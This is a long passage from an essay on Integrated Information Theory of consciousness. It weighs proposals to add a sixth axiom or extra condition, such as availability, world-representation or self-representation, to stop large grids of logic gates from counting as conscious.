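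Albantakis and colleagues present IIT's postulates as necessary and sufficient conditions, while *The integrated information Φ of an integrate and fire network*, which uses version 3.0, calls them necessary conditions. Hendren (2024), in *IIT Wiki*, divides the theory's method into six steps: introspect, express the findings in causal terms, identify the structure of experience with a cause–effect structure, account for particular contents, test the theory in humans, and extrapolate beyond humans. The identity in the third step makes the postulates sufficient, and it is made before the theory is tested. Systems that have a high Φ but none of a brain's other features come up only in the sixth step, after the tests.

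Virgil Griffith, who had recently finished a doctorate under Christof Koch, one of IIT's leading advocates, agreed with Aaronson that a large Φ is at most necessary for consciousness. In letters that Aaronson published, he wrote that Tononi might have to "wash his hands of sufficiency claims" to win over hard scientists. A reader named Patrick inferred that the theory's strange predictions would then disappear. Aaronson answered that IIT would still predict that a two-dimensional grid of gates simulating a human brain might be conscious, while a machine running the same simulation on a one-dimensional tape could not be, even though the two behaved identically. He found this bizarre but said he could accept it if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to. A condition that only screens the systems IIT already accepts would leave this prediction in place, because it can't restore a system that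 IIT has rejected.

Chalmers wasn't sure that a high Φ is even necessary for consciousness. He imagined looking at a scene while listening to unrelated music through headphones. The brain systems behind the two experiences might share very little information, so a highly conscious person might have quite a low Φ. He acknowledged that interactions between sight and hearing would raise the figure, but had not worked out by how much. If he is right, IIT with an added condition would still miss some conscious systems.

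### Availability to a subject

Chalmers's candidate for a sixth axiom is that conscious experiences are always available to a subject. In his view, every experience belongs to someone who can use it. For example, a driver who sees a red light can brake, remember the light or mention it.

To become part of IIT, the axiom would need a matching postulate about physical systems, and Chalmers did not have one. He said he did not know how to express availability in terms of information or computation. He thought the information in an experience might have to be able to play the right sort of computational role, but he did not know what sort that was. He suggested that perhaps the visual system uses its information in the right way and a grid does not.

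He also described a method for finding further axioms, which may remain useful even if this candidate fails. One would use the judgment that grids and expander graphs are not conscious to work out what the missing feature has to rule out, while reflecting on one's own experience to check whether people's experiences really have that feature. This partly answers the complaint that a condition chosen because grids fail it has no basis in the theory. It won't persuade Tononi, who does not accept the judgment about grids as evidence.

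Other critics have also called the axioms incomplete. Blanco (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory and Panpsychism*, argued that IIT must revisit them and specify further restrictions to avoid the charge of panpsychism. Ruan and Li attributed the problem to a gap between two levels of the theory. They saw the first level as more about autonomous systems, or systems that have reached some other critical complexity, with the claims about consciousness entering at the second. On that reading, a grid could meet the postulates by being autonomous, and the missing condition would be whatever separates conscious systems from merely autonomous ones.

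McQueen also objected that nobody has proved the five axioms are the only relevant facts, and he wrote a sixth while combining IIT with illusionism, the view that experiences only seem to have a felt quality because introspection misrepresents them. His "illusion axiom" states that experiences have physical properties that introspection typically mistakes for felt ones. The matching postulate requires a system to have properties of that type.

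Taken literally, this postulate does not exclude the simplest systems. McQueen allowed that two gates that copy each other have the type of property that introspection typically misrepresents. But he denied that there is anything it is like to be the pair, because illusionists say that there is something it is like to be a system only if it can introspect, and the pair cannot. So the pair is excluded by McQueen's redefinition of "what it is like" rather than by the added postulate. A supporter of ordinary IIT, who thinks that felt experience is real, couldn't borrow this solution without also requiring the ability to introspect.

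### What a new axiom would have to do

Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, asked whether each of Tononi's axioms is really axiomatic and whether it could constrain a theory of consciousness. He argued that each fails on at least one count, according to the summary in The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Bayne*. The first axiom, for example, might mean only that consciousness is real, which rules out very little because nearly every theory agrees. It might instead mean that consciousness depends on nothing outside itself. That would be a real constraint, but philosophers called externalists reject it because they think a person's experience depends partly on their history or surroundings.

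The same two questions apply to a sixth axiom, and it is hard to answer yes to both. Niccolò Negro, commenting on the symposium, proposed an axiom about agency. He thought IIT describes experience too passively, as a scene that is simply there, when his own experience also includes the feeling that he could change it. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch replied that the theory would end up roughly the same, because its first postulate already requires a system to have causal power over itself. If she is right, a grid already meets the physical requirement that an agency axiom would lead to. She also doubted that agency counts as an axiom, since one can conceive of conscious creatures that have no feeling of agency.

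Availability may have the same problem. If "using" an experience means only that it has effects within the system, the grid passes. If it means guiding speech and action, the grid fails, but a dreamer who can neither speak nor move may fail too. A successful postulate would need a definition of "use" between these two, and Chalmers left that open.

Bayne had a more general doubt about such lists. He wrote in the symposium that introspection tells him what it is like to be him right now, and that it might reveal features that his experience, or even all human experience, must have. But he struggled to see how it could reveal the essential features of every possible form of consciousness. Even if human experience is always unified, for instance, he doubted that introspection gives anyone a reason to think the same of octopuses and other cephalopods. This undermines any claim that the list of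 axioms is sufficient, whether it has five or six.

Mørch defended the axioms by arguing that people have good evidence of consciousness in anyone who can describe their experiences, and in similar animals, but that a theory that also covers AI or unresponsive patients needs a principle that goes beyond this evidence. She suggested that experiments and introspection could support each other. If a postulate does well in experiments on humans, that is a reason to trust the judgment about experience behind it, and that judgment is then a reason to extend the postulate to unfamiliar systems. By her reasoning, an added condition meant to apply to grids would need an axiom behind it as well as brain data, because a grid has almost nothing in common with a person who can describe their experiences.

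Two other participants would hold the axioms to a lower standard. The philosopher Colin Klein compared them to Euclid's postulates, which define a kind of space without guaranteeing that physical space is of that kind. On his approach, anyone can add an axiom and study the resulting model, and the hard part is showing that the model fits the world. Garrett Mindt suggested treating the axioms as "defeasible characteristics" that researchers could revise as experimental results came in. Either approach would make a sixth axiom easier to introduce, because nobody would have to show that it is self-evident. Tononi would also lose his main reason for being confident about the grid, since a list open to revision may well be incomplete.

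### What a revision could keep

The claim that a revised theory keeps "the rest of IIT" is vague, because a revision might keep some parts and give up others. At least five parts matter here: the route from axioms to postulates, the intrinsic definition (only a system's own causal powers determine whether it is conscious), the exact calculation, exclusion, and the identity between an experience and a cause–effect structure.

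How much survives depends on the kind of revision. The last row of the table refers to weak IIT, the view that integrated information is a useful correlate of consciousness but not identical to it.

| Revision | Route from axioms | Intrinsic definition | Exact calculation | Exclusion | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New axiom, with a postulate about the system's own structure | kept | kept | kept if the postulate has a formula | kept | kept for fewer structures |
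| Condition on the structure, with no axiom behind it | kept for the original five | kept | kept if the condition has a formula | kept | kept for fewer structures |
| Condition on the system's link to the world | kept for the original five | lost | needs data about the surroundings | kept | lost |
| McQueen's illusionist version | kept, but the axioms describe how experience seems | kept | kept for Φ, with no measure of introspection | kept | lost |
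| Weak IIT | optional | optional | kept as a measurement | optional | lost |

The first two revisions keep the identity in a restricted form. Every experience would still be a cause–effect structure, but some cause–effect structures would no longer be experiences. A supporter would have to explain why a structure that meets all of IIT's original requirements can still fail to be an experience. An axiom would begin to explain this, whereas a condition added without an axiom would look like an exception made for grids.

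The identity is not the only way to connect Φ with consciousness. Mørch, in *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, separates IIT's claim that all and only systems with a maximum of Φ are conscious from its claim that this follows from the axioms. Researchers can test the first claim, at least in principle, by checking whether lowering the Φ of a brain area makes a person lose consciousness. The second rests on philosophical argument alone. She reports that by 2016 Chalmers considered IIT best understood as a fundamental law of nature that specifies when simple conscious things combine into a conscious whole. On this view, people could know the law only from evidence.

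An extra clause is easier to add to a law of this kind than to an identity. The law's supporters wouldn't have to derive the clause from reflection on experience, but the clause would make the law less simple and would need its own evidence. Bayne would go further and give up the axiomatic method. He proposes that researchers look for signs of consciousness that tend to occur together, and then for the mechanism that explains why they do. Integrated information could still turn out to be part of that mechanism, but nobody could know that in advance.

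### Three ways to combine a condition with Φ

Even if supporters agreed on a condition and on a measure, C, of how well a system meets it, they would still have to decide how to combine C with Φ. One option is a yes/no filter, which leaves Φ unchanged if C reaches a threshold and otherwise sets the amount of consciousness to zero. Another is to multiply Φ by C. A third is to take the smaller of Φ and C. The table applies all three rules to invented numbers, with the filter's threshold set at 100.

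| Invented system | Φ | C | Filter | Product | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 800 |
| Grid | 5,000 | 10 | 0 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Larger grid | 500,000 | 10 | 0 | 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Larger grid that just reaches the threshold | 500,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 50,000,000 | 100 |

Multiplication ranks the brain above the first grid but not above the second. Since Φ has no upper limit, a big enough grid will overtake the brain under this rule unless its C is exactly zero or shrinks as the grid grows. The filter excludes both of those grids but not the last one, which barely meets the condition. Because a system's whole Φ counts once it reaches the threshold, that grid is rated 500 times as conscious as the brain.

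Taking the smaller of Φ and C gives all three grids low results, but it works only if Φ and C share a scale. If someone measured C in units a thousand times smaller, every value of C would be a thousand times larger. The brain's result would then be 1,000, limited by its Φ, and the second grid's would be 10,000, although neither system had changed. Multiplying Φ by C avoids this problem, because a change of units multiplies every result by the same amount and does not change the ranking.

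The third rule treats Φ as an upper limit on consciousness, as a commenter called anders suggested under Aaronson's post. Anders compared a grid to a cup of coffee with high entropy, in which a lot may be happening but none of it is meaningful. He thought a better measure would count only activity that had a meaningful relation to the rest of the world. Aaronson thought Φ might be an upper limit but doubted even that, because a system with a small Φ can perfectly simulate one with a large Φ.

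Aaronson also objected to arbitrary formulas. When another commenter proposed measuring consciousness by the amount of information needed to predict a system's behaviour, Aaronson asked why not use the number of computational steps inside the system, or the sum or product of the two. Supporters of an added condition would have to answer a similar question. Someone might conclude by reflection that experiences are always available to a subject, but it is hard to see how they could decide the same way whether to multiply availability by Φ or take the smaller of the two.

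### Whether exclusion or the condition comes first

These rules concern how conscious a system is. Exclusion first determines which system is conscious, and an added condition could apply before or after that step.

Applying exclusion before or after the added condition can change which systems count as conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a whole has a φs of 50 and represents nothing, while a part of it has a φs of 10 and represents things. If exclusion comes first, it selects the whole, which then fails the condition. The part isn't considered afterward, because version 4.0 continues its search only among units outside the selected set, so nothing there is conscious. If the condition comes first, it rules out the whole, and the part is conscious.

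If a whole counted as representing whatever its parts represent, the whole would meet the condition, but so would an enormous grid with a small device that represents something built into one corner.

Suppose surgeons connect a person's brain to a huge grid that represents nothing, and the combined system has a higher φs than the brain. IIT as it stands implies that one larger experience replaces the person's. If the revised theory applies exclusion before the added condition, it has the odd implication that the person's experience ends and nothing replaces it, even if the brain goes on representing its surroundings as before. Applying exclusion first also means that, in an ordinary brain, the set of units with the highest φs must meet the condition by itself. If that set lies at the back of the cortex, as Tononi thinks, and the condition requires something that only the front does, the revised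 theory implies that no human is conscious.

Putting the condition first avoids both results but changes what exclusion means. IIT draws the border of an experience around the most irreducible set of units. The revised theory would draw it around the most irreducible of the sets that meet the condition, and the axiom that every experience has a definite border gives no reason to prefer that set. Besides removing systems from IIT's list of conscious ones, the condition would add some, such as the part in the example, which has no experience of its own under the original theory.

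If the condition comes in degrees, one could multiply each candidate's φs by its C before comparing the candidates. If the part has a φs of 10 and a C of 0.9, its weighted score is 9, and the whole, with a φs of 50, overtakes it when its C passes 0.18. At that threshold, a slight change in how well the whole represents the world would end one experience and begin another. Exclusion already produces such jumps when φs changes, and weighting by C would add a second cause.

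A revised theory could avoid the question by dropping exclusion, but Mørch explains that IIT would then count nations, the internet and the galaxy as conscious, because they all have some integrated information. Almost every combination of neurons in a brain would also have a separate consciousness, including the whole brain, the brain minus one neuron, and the brain minus a different one. A condition such as representation might rule out the galaxy but probably not the brain minus one neuron, which represents nearly everything the whole brain does.

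Without exclusion, IIT would also lose an explanation of anaesthesia. An anaesthetised brain still has some integrated information, so the theory has to explain why the person is unconscious. Mørch suggests that the integrated information of the normally conscious area falls below that of individual neurons or small groups of neurons, which then become faintly conscious on their own. Nobody can yet measure the values precisely enough to check this.

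Here, putting exclusion first has an advantage. The neurons or small groups would score highest in the comparison, and if they failed the condition, nothing in the area would be conscious. If the condition came first, it would remove them from the comparison, and the larger area would stay conscious, perhaps only faintly, as long as it met the condition. Supporters of putting the condition first would need evidence that anaesthetics also stop the brain from meeting it.

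## Requiring that a system represent the world

### Experience as a view of something

A person looking at a bedroom wall seems to be aware of a wall some distance away, not of events in their own cortex. Most experiences are like this. A noise seems to come from the street, and even nausea seems to be a state of the stomach, which lies outside the part of the brain that Tononi thinks is conscious. An isolated grid of gates, by contrast, has no states that represent anything beyond the grid. If every experience presents a world, this might be the feature that Chalmers thought was missing from the axioms. The corresponding postulate would then require a conscious system to represent things outside itself.

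That postulate doesn't follow straightforwardly from the axiom, because the axiom describes how experience feels, whereas representation is a relation between a system and something else. The feeling might occur without the relation, as it seems to in a hallucination. Some proposals require a system's states to carry information about its actual surroundings, while others require an internal model that has the form of a world, whether or not it matches the real one. The axiom can also be disputed, since some people report awareness without any content.

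Representation could not replace integration as the test for consciousness. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, note that many brain areas still respond to sensory stimuli in deep sleep, when the sleeper experiences almost nothing. When each eye sees a different picture and the person is aware of only one, the unseen picture still drives activity throughout the visual system. A revised theory would therefore need both conditions, and it would have to define representation precisely enough to be used alongside Φ.

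### What a system knows beyond its sensors

The mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature, but few people would say that it contains a model of the weather. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, use a narrower idea. They define representations as internal models of the environment that can guide an agent even without sensory information. Their measure, R, is the information that internal states carry about the world beyond what the sensors currently show. If W is the state of the world, M the internal states and S the sensors, the standard expression for this quantity is

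R = H(W | S) − H(W | S, M),

where H(W | S) is the uncertainty that remains about the world when one knows only the sensors, and H(W | S, M) is what remains when one knows the internal states as well.

Suppose a ball is directly above an agent and is equally likely to be moving left or right. The agent's sensor detects the ball but not its direction. If the agent has stored the ball's previous position, its internal state removes one bit of uncertainty, and R is 1. If its internal unit only copies the sensor, R is 0.

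Marstaller and his co-authors evolved artificial neural networks and networks of gates with probabilistic rules to sort objects into categories. They used a genetic algorithm, which copies the most successful candidates with random changes. They tracked R as the networks evolved, and they argue that we should expect adaptation to produce an ability to represent relevant features of the environment.

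An isolated grid has an R of zero, however many gates it has. It has no sensors, and its states vary independently of its surroundings, so knowing them removes no uncertainty about anything outside. Multiplying Φ by R would exclude isolated grids of every size only because R is exactly zero. But Marstaller and colleagues designed R to study cognition and set no threshold above which a system would be conscious. The value of R also depends on which features of the world one includes in W and how probable one takes them to be.

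### Closed systems that carry information about the world

In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2020) make information about the environment part of the definition of consciousness. They look for processes that contain everything relevant to their own future and that also carry information about their surroundings. Let Y be the present state of a process, Y′ its next state and E the present state of its environment. The flow of information into the process is

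J = I(Y′; E | Y),

which is how much the environment adds to a prediction of Y′ for someone who already knows Y. When J is zero, the process is informationally closed.

Closure alone is easy to achieve, since anything cut off from the rest of the world has it. The theory therefore adds a second quantity, called non-trivial informational closure, or NTIC:

NTIC = I(Y′; E) − I(Y′; E | Y).

The first term is the information the environment carries about the process's next state. The second removes any of that information that the process does not already contain. According to the theory, a process is conscious if and only if it is closed and its NTIC is above zero. The amount of NTIC is its level of consciousness, and its present state is the content of its experience.

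A single unit next to a lamp shows how the two quantities are used together. The lamp alternates between on and off at each step, and an observer does not know in advance whether it starts on or off. The figures follow from the definitions.

| What the unit does | NTIC (bits) | J (bits) | Meets the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates by itself, in step with the lamp | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Copies the lamp without error | 1 | 0 | yes |
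| Copies the lamp but makes an error one time in ten | 0.32 | 0.21 | no, because it is not closed |
| Alternates by itself, with no relation to the lamp | 0 | 0 | no, because its closure is trivial |

Chang and colleagues think that perfect copying is rare in nature, because sensors are noisy and show only part of the environment. In practice, they expect a process to become closed by modelling its environment, as the unit that keeps time with the lamp does. They use the failure of noisy copying to explain why reflexes involve little or no experience, and to explain blindsight, in which people with brain damage can avoid obstacles that they report seeing poorly or not at all. The theory also explains why nobody is aware of their individual neurons, which are too erratic to predict themselves. The average activity of a large group of neurons is much steadier, so closure is more likely at that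 coarser scale.

Strictly, the requirement that J be zero excludes anyone who can be surprised by events around them. A slammed door, for example, changes what a person experiences next in a way that could not be predicted from their brain state just before it. Chang and colleagues allow a minimal flow of information to correct the brain's model when they discuss how a brain might achieve closure, so the definition needs some tolerance, which they do not specify.

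An isolated grid, taken as a whole, does not qualify as conscious. Chang and colleagues state that an isolated closed process is not conscious, and they show that joining one to a conscious process adds nothing to that process's level of consciousness. Parts of the grid can still qualify, because the theory counts anything outside a process as its environment, including the rest of the same machine. If one of the two gates that copy each other starts on and the other off, each gate alternates and carries one bit of information about the other's next state. Gate A is then like the unit that keeps time with the lamp, with gate B as the lamp, so A qualifies as conscious. If the wiring were the same but all four states of the pair were equally likely, A's present state would carry no information about its next one, and A would not qualify.

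Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not pick out a unique environment, and that two conscious processes, taken together with their two environments, also meet the definition as a single process. The theory therefore leaves open whether there are one, two or three conscious beings. They suggest that some notion of integration might help, and IIT already has one. A combined theory could use exclusion to find the complex, treat everything outside it as the environment, and then calculate NTIC. In the example, the complex is the pair of gates, and nothing outside the pair carries information about it, so the pair would correctly fail the requirement.

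A combination of this kind would use only one formula from Information Closure Theory, because the two theories otherwise disagree. Chang and colleagues hold that some feed-forward networks could be conscious, and that one system could have several conscious processes at different scales. They also suggest that cutting a densely connected network in half might leave neither half conscious, though they call this prediction premature. IIT predicts two conscious halves. The evidence for their theory is limited so far. They cite two studies of the salamander retina in which groups of cells carried information about both coming stimuli and their own future activity. This is what NTIC requires, but Mayner and colleagues hold that a retina's internal organisation makes it incapable of consciousness. If they are right, the studies show how common NTIC is but provide little evidence about experience.

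### Coherence in space, time and cause

In *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness*, Safron (2020) argues that integrated information gives rise to consciousness only in a system that has a point of view and generates a model of itself and its world, and that this model must be coherent in space, time and cause. A system can carry a great deal of information about its surroundings without having such a model. The model's contents must be consistent enough for things to have places relative to one another. Changes in those relations make up time, and regularities in the changes make up causes. For example, a model of a breakfast table might place a cup to the left of a plate, keep it there while the eyes move, and predict that the cup would fall if someone pushed it over the edge.

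Safron combines three bodies of work. IIT contributes the idea of a unified system. Global workspace theory contributes the idea that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The account of world models comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. According to this principle, anything that persists must behave as though it predicts its surroundings. In standard notation, the quantity that such a system keeps low is

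F = D[q(w) ‖ p(w)] − E_q[log p(s | w)].

Here w is a possible state of the world and s is the sensory signal. The system's expectation before the signal is p(w), and its estimate after it is q(w). The first term measures how far the estimate has moved from the expectation, and the second measures how well the estimate accounts for the signal. A system therefore does best when it predicts accurately with a simple model. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, a follow-up from 2022, uses IIT to explain why there is anything it is like to be a physical system, and workspace theory to explain how a brain carries out the functions of consciousness.

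The free energy principle does not exclude trivial systems by itself. Safron accepts that even a rock counts as a very poor model, because its persistence amounts to an implicit prediction that the forces between its molecules will hold it together. The rock cannot anticipate particular events or respond to them, so it wears away. The requirement for coherence separates rocks from animals. Safron also requires a system to have goals and a body, although the body may be a richly structured virtual one. By his criteria, all mammals are conscious, and possibly all vertebrates and insects. He contrasts this with IIT, which he takes to imply that even an elementary particle could be conscious.

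Safron writes that a system without a connection to external reality could have arbitrarily high integrated information and no subjective experience, so an isolated grid fails his test however large it is. He also denies that anything can be conscious without activity that changes over time, which excludes an idle grid. IIT allows consciousness without such activity. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a 2021 review, lists IIT's panpsychist consequences among the problems that his combination helps to solve. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness*, a 2025 review, places more emphasis on autonomy, describing a conscious system as one that also regulates its interactions with its environment.

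Safron would change more of IIT than what it implies about grids. He thinks an AI running on an ordinary computer could probably be conscious, because one might calculate integration over the repeating cycles of a program instead of over the hardware. IIT rules this out. He also proposes keeping the original version of IIT for consciousness and adding a second version, with a relaxed exclusion postulate, for studying causes in general. Someone who wanted to preserve as much of IIT as possible could adopt his requirement for a world model without these other changes.

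Any theory built on the free energy principle seems to take the distinction between a system and its world for granted. The 2022 paper *The why of the phenomenal aspect of consciousness* makes this objection to Safron. IIT offers a possible answer, since exclusion determines which units belong to a complex without referring to anything outside it. Safron suggests that a complex's border is also the boundary across which it has to infer the state of the world. The lack of a measure is harder to remedy. F measures how well a model predicts, and Safron describes the three kinds of coherence only in words, so one can apply his test to a rock or a monkey but not to a borderline case.

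In *Resonant closure*, Arneth (2026) suggests that consciousness arises when a system's predictions and its incoming sensory signals become so closely coupled that the system exchanges as little informational entropy as possible with its environment, while its internal activity stays rich. He calls the proposal compatible with IIT but distinct from it. An isolated grid receives no sensory signals, so it would not qualify as conscious. Read literally, the proposal would also exclude a dreamer whose brain is ignoring the senses, unless signals from elsewhere in the brain count as sensory.

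### Matching in IIT

Tononi's group has its own account of how experience relates to the world, and it does not make that relation a requirement. Mayner and colleagues begin with the question of how far a stimulus is responsible for the state of some set of units in a complex. Let p be the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q its average probability over all possible stimuli. The triggering coefficient is

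t = log₂(p / q) / log₂(1 / q),

or zero if the stimulus makes the state less likely. If a state has an average probability of 1/4 and a certain stimulus raises it to 1/2, then t is 1/2. If the stimulus makes the state certain, t is 1.

Perceptual richness is the portion of Φ that a stimulus triggers. It is the sum of the integrated information of all distinctions and relations, with each distinction weighted by its triggering coefficient and each relation by the average coefficient of the distinctions it joins. Perceptual differentiation is the same sum for a series of stimuli, with each distinction or relation that appears counted once, at its highest value. It is high when the stimuli trigger structures that are both rich and different from one another. Matching is how much more perceptual differentiation an environment's typical stimuli produce, on average, than random stimuli do.

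Mayner and colleagues test these measures on two simulated networks of 13 units. Each has eight lower units that read one sensor apiece, four detectors above them and a single unit at the top. The detectors in one network respond to a segment of two or three active sensors in a row, and those in the other respond to one or three active sensors, which they call a "centered odd". In a condition they call "dreaming", they cut the segment network off from its sensors and switched every unit off. The network still had 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a Φ of 404.44. They calculated these figures from a sample of the structure and assumed that the network formed a complex.

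They then present the segment network with three active sensors in a row in three environments. In the first, a process regularly produces segments of three. In the second, a process produces only segments of two, which sometimes overlap to look like three. The third is pure noise. The network ends up in the same state each time, so it specifies the same structure and, according to IIT, has the same experience. Only the first environment contains a process that this experience could represent.

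When both networks receive a segment of three, they enter identical states, but their cause–effect structures differ because their detectors would have reacted differently to other stimuli. The input means a segment in one network and a centered odd in the other. This supports the researchers' view that a stimulus triggers a meaning that the wiring already supplies.

As they expected, each network matched the environment it suited. In 32 trials of four stimuli each, the segment network scored higher among segments and the other scored higher among centered odds. They had designed the networks to do this, so the result shows that the measure works as intended but shows nothing about experience.

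In this account, evolution, development and learning produce a good match by shaping a brain's wiring until the brain's meanings suit the causes it has to deal with. High matching requires a large complex, an environment rich in causes, strong connections between the two, and wiring that has adapted to that environment, whereas an experience requires only the complex. The researchers add that one could define a similar measure for computers, but it would describe them only from the outside.

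Someone who wanted to add a condition to IIT could still borrow these measures. Perceptual richness has an advantage over R and NTIC because it is a portion of Φ and so has the same units, which means that taking the smaller of perceptual richness and Φ would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. An isolated grid would score zero, since no stimulus triggers any of its states, but unfortunately a dreamer would also score close to zero.

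Matching is more promising because one could treat it as a lasting capacity. A sleeping brain would pass if it would respond richly to its usual environment after waking. But the definition allows any choice of environment. A system that responds more richly to some series of stimuli than to random ones matches an environment that reliably supplies that series, so one could probably find an environment that a grid with inputs would match. To prevent this, the condition would have to assign each system a particular environment, such as the one in which it evolved or learned.

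Experiments with people support matching as a measure of meaning, though not as a condition for consciousness. In brain scans, Tononi's group found that cortical activity was more varied when people watched a film than when they watched television noise, and more varied when the film's scenes were in order than when they were scrambled. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, variety was greater for clips viewers found more meaningful. These results show that experience has more content when the brain finds more to interpret. But someone watching television noise is still conscious and sees a flickering surface spread out in space, so the results do not show that experience disappears when there is nothing to interpret.

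### Simulated agents that evolve

If matching comes from adaptation, integration and fit to the environment might be expected to increase together as a population evolves. Researchers have tested this with animats, simulated agents whose brains are small networks of logic gates. *Integrated Information and State Differentiation* (2016) describes the usual design. Sensors receive signals only from outside the network, motors send them only to the outside, and internal elements connect to other parts of the network. Sensors and motors therefore can't belong to the complex, so any integration has to come from the internal elements. A genetic algorithm favours the agents that perform best.

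In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved agents that had to cross randomly generated mazes as quickly as possible. Tononi and Koch report that over 60,000 generations, better-adapted animats had higher integrated information in their main complex. A 2013 follow-up, *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, states a more limited relationship in its title. If the minimum rises with fitness, a successful agent needs at least a certain amount of complexity but may have more.

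Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*, used a task resembling Tetris. Blocks of different sizes fell towards the animat, which had to catch some and avoid others. It could succeed only by combining its sensor readings with memory. As the animats adapted, the number of distinctions in the main complex rose. Integrated information also rose, by an amount that depended on the complexity of the environment. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, a 2020 study of animats in groups, similarly found that integrated information was significantly lower in two setups where an animat's success did not depend on its interactions with others.

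Tononi and Koch explain the trend by arguing that an integrated brain can fit more functions into a small number of elements and connections than a brain made of separate modules can. Natural selection would therefore favour integration, but only while parts are scarce and the task is demanding. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change* (2015), Albantakis and Tononi began with animats that had adapted perfectly to a block-catching task within 30,000 generations. Some had integrated brains and others had modular brains with a Φ of zero, so perfect performance on that task does not require integration.

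Integration and fit to an environment are distinct properties, since an isolated grid can be integrated without fitting any environment, and the modular animats fit theirs without being integrated. A condition on representation would therefore add something to IIT that Φ doesn't already measure. But if evolution tends to produce both properties together in animals that face demanding environments, comparing such animals won't reveal which of the two matters for consciousness. Brains that stay integrated but lose contact with the world would be the clearest cases.

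### Dreams and brains cut off from the world

During a vivid dream, sounds and lights in the bedroom have little influence on what the dreamer experiences. Mayner and colleagues note that people under certain anaesthetics can also be highly conscious while severely disconnected from their surroundings. In their terms, the triggering coefficients are close to zero. These people can describe their experiences afterwards, so the requirement that a conscious system represent the world is false if it means having a working link to the present environment.

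A supporter can reply that a dream still uses a model of the world that the dreamer acquired while awake. Mayner and colleagues provide good evidence for this, although they draw a different conclusion. People dream of faces, animals, places and colours, and not of things they would be unable to experience when awake. The connections that interpret stimuli while people are awake generate similar patterns of activity when they dream. The reply also fits Marstaller and colleagues' definition, under which something is a representation only if it can work without the senses. Chang and colleagues have no specific answer to dreaming. They speculate that the rest of the brain may serve as the environment of its conscious part, but by the same reasoning one gate in a pair could serve as the environment of the other.

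The reply seems right about dreams, but it changes what the condition has to measure. A dream of a beach carries no information about the bedroom, or about what is happening on any beach that night, so R would be about zero. The dream does reflect general facts, such as that dropped things fall and that faces have two eyes, but these don't raise R either. Information is a reduction in uncertainty, and there is no uncertainty about something that never varies. Getting a value above zero would require imagining a range of worlds in which such facts differ, and comparing how the dreamer's brain would have turned out in each. R would then measure how strongly the world has shaped the brain, which is a fact about the brain's past.

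Defining a world model in this way implies that two physically identical systems can differ in consciousness because their histories differ. Suppose a freak accident assembled loose atoms into an exact copy of a dreaming person's brain (a "swampman", after a thought experiment by Donald Davidson). The copy would have no world model, because no world has shaped it, so it would experience nothing even though its cause–effect structure would be the same as the dreamer's. This would contradict IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure. It would also be odd, since the copy would wake up and describe the same dream.

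A more realistic case is a brain organoid that has never received a signal from outside. It has learned nothing, but its genes are the product of a long evolution. Supporters of the requirement would have to decide whether inherited wiring counts as a world model. Presumably it should, because otherwise a newborn baby could not have a first experience. It is also unclear whether designed wiring counts, as in the networks that Mayner and colleagues wired by hand to suit particular environments. If an engineer's knowledge of the world can take the place of learning, an engineer could make a grid meet the requirement by building that knowledge into it.

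Defining a world model by its present structure, whatever produced it, would avoid these commitments. The swampman would then dream as the original does, and IIT's identity would still hold for the structures that qualify. This definition would also bring the condition closer to the axiom, which concerns how experience seems. But "representing the world" would then mean only having the form of a world, and a grid already has part of that form. According to Grasso and colleagues, the grid's cause–effect structure has the four properties that make experienced space feel extended, and space is one of Safron's three kinds of coherence. Excluding the grid would therefore depend on the other two, time and cause, and Safron provides no measure of either.

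## Requiring that a system represent itself

A person dreaming of a beach is no longer aware of the bedroom, but their brain may still track its own activity. Requiring conscious systems to represent themselves might therefore avoid the problem that dreams pose for requiring them to represent the world. Whether a system meets the requirement could also depend only on its present structure, so IIT could still identify experiences with cause–effect structures, though only with some of them.

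"Representing itself" can mean many things. A brain represents part of its body when it tracks the position of its arm, and one of its own processes when it registers what it is paying attention to. A person writing a diary represents a whole life. The condition would wrongly exclude different conscious creatures depending on which kind of self-representation it requires.

### Suggestions from Aaronson's readers

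The mathematician Timothy Gowers, commenting on Aaronson's first post, thought it obvious in advance that Φ could not be the right measure, because its definition does not involve self-reflection. He had in mind a higher-level brain process that can interrupt an automatic one, as when someone drives a familiar route without thinking until they notice they have missed a turn. The higher-level process in some sense reflects on the lower one, and a brain can have several such layers. Gowers suggested that a system is more conscious the more layers it has. He said any good theory should include something like this, but he did not propose a formula.

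Another commenter, Ross, came closer to a definition. His "Quine Criteria" (a quine is a program that prints its own code) require a system to model both the inputs it expects and its own functioning. Both models may be approximate, but the system must be able to tell them apart. Ross calls the system F and some of its outputs E, for "ego". The environment alters E slightly and sends it back to F as E′. F must always contain an approximation of itself, and the accuracy required depends on how much information E and E′ share. Similarly, a person who hears her voice echo in a stairwell can attribute the echo to the stairwell only if she knows how she sounds. Ross did not know how to build this into Φ and asked for help.

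Taken strictly, the Quine Criteria make the environment relevant again, because E′ exists only if something outside the system returns its signals. A silent, motionless dreamer would fail them unless the rest of the brain counted as the environment.

A third commenter, Shmi Nux, proposed measuring any algorithm by how many bits of its own code it can analyse and what share of its total code that is. A quine scores 100% on the second measure but very low on the first, while an insect might score low on the second. Both measures are hard to apply to a brain, which has no code separate from its wiring.

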